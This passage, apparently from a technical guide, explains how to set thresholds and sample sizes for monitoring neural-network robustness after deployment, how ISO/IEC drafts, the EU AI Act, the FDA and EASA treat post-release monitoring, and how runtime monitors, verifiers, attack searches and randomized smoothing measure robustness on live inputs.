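Relevance is a poor basis for an automatic alarm because a person has to judge whether the ranking for each input is acceptable, and ISO/IEC warn that generalising from those judgements amplifies the reviewer's bias. Testing reachability requires whole sequences of inputs and actions, and a sample can easily miss the few sequences that end badly. ISO/IEC recommend statistical tests of reachability only when the range of possible outputs is small enough to cover. In service, it is usually simpler to monitor the controlled system's state directly, for instance the drone's height above the ground.

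### Setting the threshold

The ISO/IEC draft requires the team to set its threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use and accepted good practice. It does not specify threshold values. It describes three quantities that a threshold can apply to: the drop in performance between normal and perturbed conditions, the share of test cases that fail, and the estimated probability of a violation. It also covers estimates of the Lipschitz constant and measures of curvature, but recommends these only for comparing networks.

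A limit on the drop in robustness needs to be paired with a minimum level for the baseline. CARD-Deck, from the previous section, would pass almost any limit on the drop because it had practically no robustness to lose.

One way to choose the minimum robust fraction is to start from how many changed answers the owner could accept. At a robust fraction of 0.85, perturbations within the stated limits could change the answer on at most 15% of parts, or 1,500 a day. The actual number will be far smaller, because ordinary noise is seldom the worst possible noise. If the owner could accept 1,500, the threshold is safe. Otherwise the team can add simulated noise to the images, measure how often the answer changes, and set a second threshold on that rate, which in the example is 1 in 10,000, or about one part a day. Unlike the first threshold, the second depends on the simulated noise resembling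 the real noise.

A single threshold for the whole domain can also raise a false alarm. In the earlier example of label shift, an overall threshold of 0.70 would trigger an alarm when the robust fraction fell to 0.66, although the robust fraction within each class had not changed. Separate thresholds set just below each class's robust fraction would avoid this false alarm. The draft requires the team to compare the robustness of each part of the domain with that part's threshold, and to justify how it divided the domain.

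### How many inputs for a rare failure

Suppose the team tests n independent inputs with simulated noise and no answer changes. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. With 300 clean results the bound is 1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 (the exact figure is 29,956). If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, a sample of that size would come out clean less than 5% of the time.

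Any failure in the sample raises the requirement.

| Failures found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Inputs for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 77,500 |

The team has to pick a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 30,000 inputs, finds one failure and then carries on to 47,400, it has given itself two chances to pass. A network whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

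The test also often fails networks that meet the requirement. A network with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 inputs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. A team that expects its network to be only a few times better than the limit should plan for a larger sample and allow some failures.

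In practice, the most important requirement is that the inputs are independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per clip and ρ is the correlation between results within a clip. With 100 clips of 300 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 199 independent inputs, and the bound is 1.5% instead of 0.01%. If the correlation is unknown, the cautious choice is to count each clip as one input, which gives a bound of 3%.

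The bound covers only the mix of inputs in the sample. If 5% of the inputs come from the night shift, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 1,500 of them, and a clean result there supports a bound of only 1 in 500. A team that needs a bound of 1 in 10,000 for the night shift has to collect 30,000 inputs from that shift.

Some systems will never collect enough data. The production line supplies 30,000 parts in three days, but a hospital scanner that handles 40 patients a day would need about two years to reach the same number. By then the patients, the scanner and the network may all have changed. The owner can accept a weaker bound, pool data from several hospitals if they are similar enough, or rely on proofs for part of the domain. One month's data from such a scanner cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

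### How many inputs for a robust fraction

Local robustness fails far more often than 1 time in 10,000, so the aim is to choose a sample large enough to detect a given drop in the robust fraction.

Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives a requirement of about 540 inputs before release and 540 in service. With a larger reference sample, fewer inputs are needed in service. For the 2,000 reference images in the example, about 300 new ones are enough. To detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.89, each sample would need about 11,600 inputs.

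Verification time limits the sample size. With a limit of five minutes per input, as in Le and Cao's experiment, verifying 300 inputs takes at most 25 hours on one machine, which fits a weekly schedule. A sample of 11,600 could take 40 days. An attack is usually much faster, but a team that uses one has to use it for both the baseline and every later check.

### Reference data and stored proofs

ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of test data. A *common dataset* is a collection of representative inputs that a program then perturbs. *Instance-level contrastive data* consists of pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition under test, such as photographs of the same part in good and poor light. *Set-level contrastive data* consists of separate normal and abnormal collections, which may differ in size and origin.

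A common dataset is usually the best choice for monitoring, because the team can collect the same kind of data again after deployment and apply the same perturbations. Paired samples isolate a cause better, but a live system rarely produces them, so someone has to make them. Two separate collections are the easiest to find, but they are also the hardest to interpret because they may differ in unintended ways.

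For every kind of data, ISO/IEC require the organisation to document and justify how it selected, generated or altered the data. They also advise keeping test data independent of the training data in meaning, as well as using separate files. Two photographs of the same scratched part, for example, are separate files but test nearly the same thing. The reference images also have to stay out of all later training. If a team fine-tunes on them, the robust fraction can rise on those images without rising elsewhere, and the team can no longer use them as a baseline.

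The measurement should use the network exactly as it will run. If a team measures the full-precision version but deploys a quantized one, its baseline describes a different network from the one in operation. ISO/IEC recommend statistical tests when a change of hardware or software alters the arithmetic, and require those tests to account for each affected operation and any reordering of calculations.

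For each proof, the team should keep the exact property and network file, the verifier's version and settings, and any intermediate bounds or search records the tool can export. Later verification can start from these records, but not from a list of inputs marked "verified" alone.

### How often to reassess

The draft requires the frequency of checks to follow from the risk assessment, with high-risk uses checked more often. It gives no intervals, so the team needs its own reasoning for the ones it chooses.

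For sudden changes, the team can calculate how much harm would build up before the next check. Suppose a replacement lamp cuts the robust fraction on the production line by five percentage points the day after a check. Another 500 parts a day then lack local robustness, or about 3,500 over a week and 15,000 over a month. The owner can decide which total is tolerable.

When performance declines slowly, the time it takes to reach the threshold depends on the starting margin. If older data suggest a loss of one point a month, a network that starts at 0.90 reaches 0.85 in five months. Checking more often helps little, because a week's decline is a quarter of a point and the standard error on 300 inputs is 1.7 points. Combining several weeks of results helps more.

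Every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, a network that has not changed would raise at least one alarm in 93% of years. The baseline should therefore include a rule to account for repeated tests.

Each change the owner makes, such as a new camera, a new supplier, a retrained network or a new site, should trigger a check before normal use resumes. These checks should not wait for a scheduled date.

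### What ISO/IEC ask for after release

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The table sorts the draft's provisions accordingly.

| Stage | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Operation with fixed weights | Regularly collect data representative of actual use; test it against the original thresholds; set the frequency by risk | |
| Continuous learning | Test on both the updated and the previous data; keep the results; set the frequency by risk | |
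| Re-evaluation, such as a midlife review | Repeat the original verification and validation and the tests from operation; document how the network and the domain have changed | Test on several datasets that represent the domain as it is now |
| Retirement | | Make a final assessment, partly for the designers of the replacement |

Reusing the original thresholds is a sensible rule, because a team under pressure to keep a system running will be tempted to relax them. But if the domain grows, for example because the production line starts to handle a fifth, shinier type of part, the network may be unable to meet the old threshold even though it has not deteriorated. The team can then write and justify a new baseline for the enlarged domain, and keep testing the four old types against the original baseline.

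The double test for networks that keep learning detects when a network has adapted to this month's data but lost robustness on last year's. Data like last year's may return with the season, and a team that tests only on recent data will not discover the loss until then.

The draft's main gap is statistical, since it sets no minimum sample size, no fixed interval and no test for deciding whether a difference is real. An organisation could satisfy the wording with 50 inputs a year if its risk assessment supported this. A claim to have followed the draft therefore proves little, and an assessor has to examine the reasoning behind the numbers.

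The December 2025 draft had not become a finished standard by the summer of 2026. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), appeared as a draft on 2 February. ISO's catalogue lists the standard as under development, with voting on the draft closed. The August bulletin (ISO, 2026) lists it neither among the standards published in July nor among the final drafts then in circulation. The text may still change, and a supplier cannot truthfully claim to meet it as an international standard.

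The 2023 ISO/IEC standard on formal methods is final and has a separate clause on operation and monitoring, with one subclause on robustness on a domain of operation and another on changes in robustness. A contract that cites the standard should name that clause, because a supplier could otherwise apply only the clauses on work before release.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The EU's AI Act places its main technical duties on *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples.

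Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 72 requires the provider to run a documented monitoring system after release, collecting and analysing performance data over the AI system's lifetime to check that it still complies. Neither article specifies an ε, a robust fraction or an interval, so each provider has to choose and justify its own.

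The dates have moved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 15, now apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure
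- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts

Article 72 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. On that reading, the monitoring duty has no practical effect before the same dates.

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although Legal 500 notes that systems meant for public authorities are treated separately. A major retraining in 2028 could therefore bring an older system under Article 15 for the first time, and its owner would then need a baseline that nobody had been required to make.

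Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers no longer have to follow a Commission template for the monitoring plan, so they could build the plan around a baseline like the one above. European standards for the Act are still in preparation. Once the EU publishes their references in its Official Journal, providers that follow them will have a presumption of conformity, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Compliance with ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't create that presumption by itself.

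### Medical devices in the United States

American law addresses the same problem by letting manufacturers get changes approved in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for a network that needs regular retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that stay within it need no new submission.

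FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that such a plan have three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the procedure for releasing the update. This is close to the baseline described here, except that the regulator sees the thresholds before anyone knows the results. A manufacturer that updated its network and then picked a criterion the update happened to meet would be departing from its plan.

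The AI Act has a similar but narrower provision. Systems that continue to learn do not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment, because these changes do not count as substantial modifications.

### Aviation

The AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 regulation also amends the EU's civil aviation regulation and moves machinery to the part of the Act's Annex I where sector rules take precedence. Makers of AI for aircraft or industrial machines therefore have to look first to those rules rather than to Articles 15 and 72.

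The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning as guidance in 2024, and began consulting on more formal specifications in November 2025. The paper requires an applicant to define an *operational design domain*, the ranges and distributions of the inputs for which the network has to work. It also calls for monitoring whether inputs in service stay within those ranges and distributions, and for telling the user when they do not. The paper covers only networks whose weights stay fixed after approval, which excludes networks that keep learning in flight.

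## Checking whether inputs stay inside the verified domain

A robustness proof applies to an operational input only if that input lies in the verified domain, so this is the first thing to check in operation. Sometimes the check is exact. If the verified domain is a box of sensor readings, a program compares each reading with two stored limits. If it is a set of balls around test images, the program finds the nearest verified image and checks whether it is within ε. The second check is of little use, because a new photograph almost never matches a verified one to within 4/255 on every colour value.

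Most monitors therefore use a looser test, checking whether the input resembles the data the developers worked with. Passing this test guarantees that a proof covers the input only if the network has been verified on every input the monitor accepts.

### Limits on measured attributes

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits in the baseline, such as the production line's limits on light and camera distance. These checks require almost no computation, and an auditor can read them.

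In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their limits include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of at most 10 degrees. Of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset, only 7,868 (64%) fell within the limits. This check is worth running before release, because the written domain and the data may describe different conditions.

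Limits cannot check a condition that nobody measures. Dario and colleagues required clear daylight, but the dataset does not record the weather, so their monitor could not check it. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that engineers often write down only part of the domain of a complex autonomous system and leave the rest implicit in the data they collect. Limits on separate attributes also miss untested combinations. If the team photographed shiny parts only in dim light, a shiny part in bright light still passes every limit.

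### Boxes around neuron values

An image can satisfy every attribute limit and look normal to a person, yet lack the features the network relies on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) warns that the network may still give a confident answer for such an image. Some monitors therefore read values inside the network. Each neuron computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it, and neurons near the output tend to represent features that matter for the answer.

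In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run the trained network on its training data again and keep the inputs it classifies correctly. For each class, they store the lowest and highest value that each neuron in a chosen layer takes on these inputs. Together, these ranges form a box. In operation, the monitor looks up the box for the predicted class and raises an alarm if any neuron value lies outside it. This took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop.

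Suppose the small classifier from earlier sections computes its score, 2a − b, in two steps. Two neurons first compute p = a + b and q = a − b. The output is then 0.5p + 1.5q, which equals 2a − b. Four training inputs belong to class one.

| Training input (a, b) | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (0.7, 0.8) | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The box for class one therefore runs from 0.4 to 1.7 for p and from −0.1 to 0.3 for q. The classifier assigns three new inputs to class one.

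| New input | p | q | Inside the box? | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6) | 1.3 | 0.1 | yes | 0.27 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.0 | yes | 0.08 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 1.1 | 0.7 | no | 0.53 |

With ε at 0.1, the monitor is correct only on the first input. It accepts (0.25, 0.25), where the classifier is not locally robust, and rejects (0.9, 0.2), where the classifier is more robust than at any training input. It accepts (0.25, 0.25) because p is as low there as in the first two training inputs and q is as low as in the last two, although no training input had both a low p and a low q.

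An alarm from a box monitor is more informative than the absence of one, because a value outside the box must differ from everything recorded for that class, while a value inside may be in a part of the box that no training input reached.

### On-off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off, but they store the whole pattern across neurons for every correctly classified training input. The monitor raises a warning when a new input produces a pattern that is not stored for the predicted class.

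With many neurons, new patterns appear constantly, so the monitor needs a tolerance. The *Hamming distance* between two patterns is the number of neurons on which they differ. With a tolerance of 3, the monitor accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one on at most three neurons. In a test on German traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop sign and 25% of the 84 neurons in one layer.

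| Tolerance | Images that raised a warning | Warnings that fell on misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

At a tolerance of 3, the highest in the table, the monitor gave no warning on 95.42% of images from the same source as the training data, and 54.54% of its warnings were on real errors. This early result is encouraging, but it seems to come from a small sample. The percentages in the table exactly match a sample of 240 images, with 11 warnings at this tolerance, 6 of them on errors. If that was the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 54.54% runs from about 23% to 83%.

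Raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 would have cut the warnings on correctly classified images from 71 to 5, but it would also have reduced the errors caught from 8 to 6. That is a good trade for most uses, though a team has to find the right tolerance for its own network on held-out data.

### Several smaller boxes

Box monitors can avoid much of the empty space by using several boxes per class. Henzinger and colleagues first group similar neuron values, then draw a box around each group. In the example, the four training inputs form two groups. The first box runs from 0.4 to 0.5 for p and from 0.2 to 0.3 for q, and the second from 1.5 to 1.7 and from −0.1 to 0.1. The fragile input (0.25, 0.25) is now outside both boxes and raises an alarm, but so does (0.7, 0.6), where the classifier is robust. Smaller boxes need more training data to cover such robust inputs.

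*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) measures how much empty space the smaller boxes remove. It divides the large box into equal cells and calculates coverage, the share of cells that the small boxes touch. In an example with five points, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, a coverage of 0.28, so nearly three quarters of the large box was empty. Very low coverage can also mean that the boxes are too tight to accept anything new.

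They also draw boxes around the neuron values of training inputs that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in boxes for correct answers, marks it as uncertain if it falls in boxes of both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. A large number of uncertain inputs suggests that either the boxes are too coarse or the network does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones at that layer. The same construction would work with robust and non-robust training inputs in place of correctly classified and misclassified ones.

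### Proofs that depend on the monitor

So far the boxes only describe the training data. A box becomes a verified domain when someone proves a property for every point in it. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) does this by splitting the network at the monitored layer. The verifier starts from the box of neuron values and checks whether any point in it leads to a forbidden output, so it doesn't have to analyze the millions of pixels or the earlier layers. The result holds only for neuron values inside the box, so a monitor has to check whether each image's values fall within it.

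The researchers tried the method on an Audi network that suggests where a car should drive next. They proved that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight. Simple ranges were often too loose for a proof, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. A second trained network decided which images counted as "bending right", so its mistakes weaken the guarantee.

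The small classifier shows why tight boxes help. It is locally robust at ε = 0.1 wherever the score exceeds 0.3. The lowest score in the single large box is 0.05, which proves that the answer is class one throughout the box but is too low to prove robustness. The lowest scores in the two smaller boxes are 0.5 and 0.6, so the classifier is provably robust at every input in either box.

This last step is easy only because the classifier is linear. In a deep network, an input may have neuron values inside the box while a slightly perturbed version has values outside it. A proof that starts from the box then does not cover the perturbed version. To establish local robustness, the program also has to bound the neuron values of all perturbations up to ε and check that those bounds stay in the box, which takes more computation than reading the values once.

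### Monitors that ignore small perturbations

Tight boxes and exact patterns cause false alarms when the light changes slightly or the camera adds a little noise. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, removes many of these when building the monitor. For each training input, the method computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every monitored neuron under all perturbations up to a chosen size Δ. The box must contain these bounds as well as the recorded values. In a pattern monitor, if a neuron's bounds lie on both sides of zero, the stored pattern accepts either "on" or "off" for that neuron.

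The construction guarantees that an input within Δ of any training input raises no alarm. For example, the new input (0.31, 0.12) is within 0.02 of the training input (0.3, 0.1), but its q is 0.19, just below the first small box's lower limit of 0.2. With Δ at 0.02, a perturbation can change q by up to 0.04, so the lower limit drops to 0.16 and the input no longer raises an alarm. Δ can instead limit changes at a later layer rather than at the input.

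"Provably robust" describes the monitor here, and the network may still change its answer within Δ of a training input. Enlarging a box can also invalidate an earlier proof about it. With Δ at 0.02, the lowest score in the first small box falls from 0.5 to 0.42, which is still enough for robustness at ε = 0.1. With Δ at 0.1, it falls to 0.1 and the proof fails. The team therefore has to verify the enlarged box that the monitor will use.

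Cheng tested the method on a laboratory race track, where a network planned a vehicle's path from images. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images a second, a false alarm would occur every 80 seconds on average instead of every 16, which is still too often for a vehicle that brakes at each alarm.

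### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on the same 2,212 runway images. One used the limits on position and attitude described above. Another rejected images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training data. The third was a box monitor. Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2% of images, under a strict rule for how closely it had to locate the runway. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

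| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Neuron boxes | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the network would have been wrong on 20% of the rejected images, so the first two monitors did hardly better than chance on this test. The box monitor was clearly better. Using all three caught nearly half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images, and the error rate among the remaining images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The box monitor alone lowered it to 18.1% while rejecting about 11% of images.

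The ranking of the monitors changed when the researchers corrupted the images. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The image-property check rejected all of them, while the box monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images. But the image-property check also rejected almost everything under mild noise, when the network was still correct on about 68% of images. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

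The 2018 pattern monitor had a higher share of warnings that caught real misclassifications than any of these monitors, at 55%, even though its network misclassified only 3.27% of traffic signs. However, that result covers one class of sign and probably eleven warnings. The runway test is larger and closer to a real application, so it is the better guide to what an operator can expect.

The runway monitors are a form of *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognising inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Many such methods use the network's confidence, which is often misplaced. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan showed 10,000 pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 0.95.

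Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scoring rules cannot make up for features a network has not learned. A network learns to tell its own classes apart, but what it learns may not distinguish those classes from other things. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on distances between neuron values rated a dog as less familiar than a known image 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Box monitors use the same kind of values, so no choice of box can separate a dog from a cat if both produce the same ones.

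Detectors based on confidence did little better. When the researchers tested 14 image networks with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted an average of more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Results improved with larger networks trained on more data, but substantial errors remained on the hardest comparisons.

Detectors can also raise too many false alarms. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes a distance-based detector for language models whose false positive rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6% after the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili samples to its reference data. A high alarm rate may therefore be easy to reduce by adding a few of the new inputs to the reference data, provided that someone first confirms they are harmless.

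Monitors that read neuron values also go out of date when the network changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that these monitors are tied to the internal representations of one version of the network. After retraining or compression, a team has to record the boxes or patterns again, even if the inputs have not changed.

### Outside the domain and still robust

An alarm shows only that an input is outside the domain and therefore unfamiliar; the input may still be robust, as with the ageing sensors. In the box example, the classifier had its largest radius at the one input that raised an alarm.

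Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the network errors it catches rather than by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. One reason is that the edge of a distribution is vague. When the researchers brightened a set of test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the images become out of distribution, and a monitor that rejected the images from the first step would discard about four correct answers for every error.

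Guérin and colleagues' other reason is that networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector from the known source of each image and tested it in 54 combinations of dataset and network. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were instead blurred, brightened or altered by an attack. Real monitors also ranked differently depending on the measure, so the best detector on out-of-distribution benchmarks may not be the best at catching errors.

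A formal guarantee holds only inside the domain for which it was proved. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains that verification before release rests on assumptions about the environment, which nobody can confirm until the system is operating there. Someone therefore has to check them after deployment. An input that breaks an assumption is outside the verified domain, so the owner can't cite the proof for it, even if the network has never made a mistake on such inputs.

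An owner can sometimes infer more from a broken assumption, but only with evidence that the assumption matters for safety, which a box drawn around the training data does not provide. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) proves that if the system is rarely safe when the assumption fails, and the model used for verification is close enough to reality in this respect, then the chance of safety after a violation is below a stated bound.

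Both sides are right about different uses of a monitor. A monitor that checks whether a proof applies must reject every input outside the verified set, and it can do this exactly by comparing inputs with stored limits. If the monitor is instead used to decide which answers to distrust, it should be judged by the errors it catches, and the runway results show that current monitors catch errors poorly.

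Neither measure covers inputs that the network classifies correctly but not robustly. A team can test for these by running a verifier on, for example, 300 inputs that the monitor accepted and 300 that it rejected. If the robust fractions are 0.90 and 0.60, alarms are a useful sign of fragility. If they are 0.90 and 0.88, the difference could easily be chance, and an alarm means only that the proof does not apply. The team could enlarge the verified domain to include rejected inputs that prove to be robust, but that requires a new proof as well as a bigger box.

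## Measuring robustness around each operational input

The monitors in the previous section compare an input with stored data. Checking whether the network is robust at that input requires examining its outputs for perturbed versions of the input. Formal verification gives a lower bound on the robustness radius, and attack search gives an upper bound. Randomized smoothing also gives a lower bound, but for a noise-averaged version of the network. All three methods compare the network's outputs only with each other, so a team can run them on live inputs without knowing the correct labels.

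### Binary search with a verifier

A single conclusive verifier run at ε is enough to decide whether an input counts towards the robust fraction. Measuring the radius takes several runs but gives earlier warning, because the radius can shrink a long way before it drops below ε. When the sensors aged in the earlier example, the radius at one input fell from 0.50 to 0.30, which did not affect the robust fraction at ε = 0.1.

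The table shows a binary search for the radius of the small classifier with score 2a − b at the input (0.5, 0.2). The search starts from a range of 0 to 0.4, and the true radius is 0.267.

| Size checked | Result | Range left for the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | proof | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.3 | counterexample | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 0.25 | proof | 0.25 to 0.3 |
| 0.275 | counterexample | 0.25 to 0.275 |

Each check halves the range. If the starting range is 256 times as wide as the precision required, the search takes about eight checks.

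A *complete* verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. An *incomplete* one is faster but often stops without a conclusion. The search then treats the inconclusive result like a counterexample and tries a smaller size. The final lower bound is still proven, but the upper end of the range is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the robustness.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, timed complete and incomplete checks on a digit classifier with only 100 neurons. The complete check took 11 seconds on average and the incomplete one less than a second. Except where it returned zero, the incomplete check gave radii between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. A team that records exact radii before release and switches to the faster tool in service could therefore see some radii fall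 by half although nothing else has changed.

Comparing two different networks this way is also risky. As Liu and colleagues made their digit classifiers larger, from three layers of 100 neurons to five of 200, the average incomplete radius at correctly classified inputs fell from 0.0162 to 0.0101. This could mean that the larger network is less robust, or only that its bounds are looser.

### Searching with attacks

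If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.4 that changes the answer, the radius is at most 0.4. If the attack fails, such a perturbation may still exist. In the example, an attack that lowers only a needs a perturbation of 0.4 to change the answer, while one that also raises b needs only 0.267, so the weaker attack overestimates the radius by 50%.

In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) designed two attack-based estimates of robustness that are fast enough to use in operation. One, RR-BS, calculates the direction in which a small change to the input most reduces the network's support for its current answer. It then moves every input value by the same amount in that direction and uses binary search to find the smallest step that changes the answer.

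The other, RR-Fast, replaces the search with a straight-line approximation. Let hᵢ(t) be the score of class i after a step of size t, and let y be the class the network currently predicts. The program computes the scores at t = 0 and t = 0.01, estimates each slope hᵢ′ from the difference, and solves for the step at which class i would catch up:

t = (h_y(0) − hᵢ(0)) / (hᵢ′ − h_y′).

The estimated radius is the smallest positive t over all the other classes. In the small classifier, a step of 0.01 lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.77, a slope of −3, so the estimate is 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27. This estimate is exact because the classifier is linear. For a deep network, the estimate can be too high or too low, so it isn't a bound. If running the network once more at the estimated step gives a different answer, the estimate is an upper bound on the radius.

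Yan and Weng report that RR-BS was 3.37 times as fast as established methods and RR-Fast was 46.5 times as fast, with comparable success at detecting misclassified inputs. Attacks also save verification time, because if an attack succeeds within ε, the input is not robust and the verifier doesn't need to run.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* replaces the network's answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input. The usual procedure has five steps:

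1. Choose a noise level σ and make copies of the input, adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Run the network on a few copies to find the most common answer, called the top class.
3. Run it on a larger, separate set of copies and count how often the top class appears.
4. From that count, calculate a lower bound p on the top class's true probability, at a stated confidence such as 99.9%.
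5. If p is greater than 0.5, certify the radius. Otherwise, issue no certificate.

The certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and R is in the Euclidean norm. With σ at 0.25, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the radius from 0.32 to 0.21.

The formula gives the distance to a flat class border that the noise would cross with probability 1 − p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the same information cannot guarantee a larger radius. The small classifier's border is flat, so the formula gives the actual distance to it. At (0.5, 0.2), about 92.4% of noisy copies are still classified as "class one", and the formula gives 0.36, the Euclidean radius found earlier.

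The number of copies affects the result. The table gives certified radii for σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

If an operator cuts the number of copies from 1,000 to 100 to save computing time, the radius at an input with 90% agreement drops from 0.28 to 0.19, even though the network and the input are the same. The baseline therefore has to include σ, the number of copies and the confidence level. The confidence level applies to each input separately, so at 99.9%, a system that certifies 10,000 inputs a day could issue about ten false certificates daily.

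A smoothing certificate covers the vote, not the original network. An owner who wants the guarantee has to use the vote as the system's answer, which means running the network many times for each input. If the system still uses the original network's answer, the smoothed radius is only an indicator of that network's robustness. The network also has to classify well under noise, which usually requires special training.

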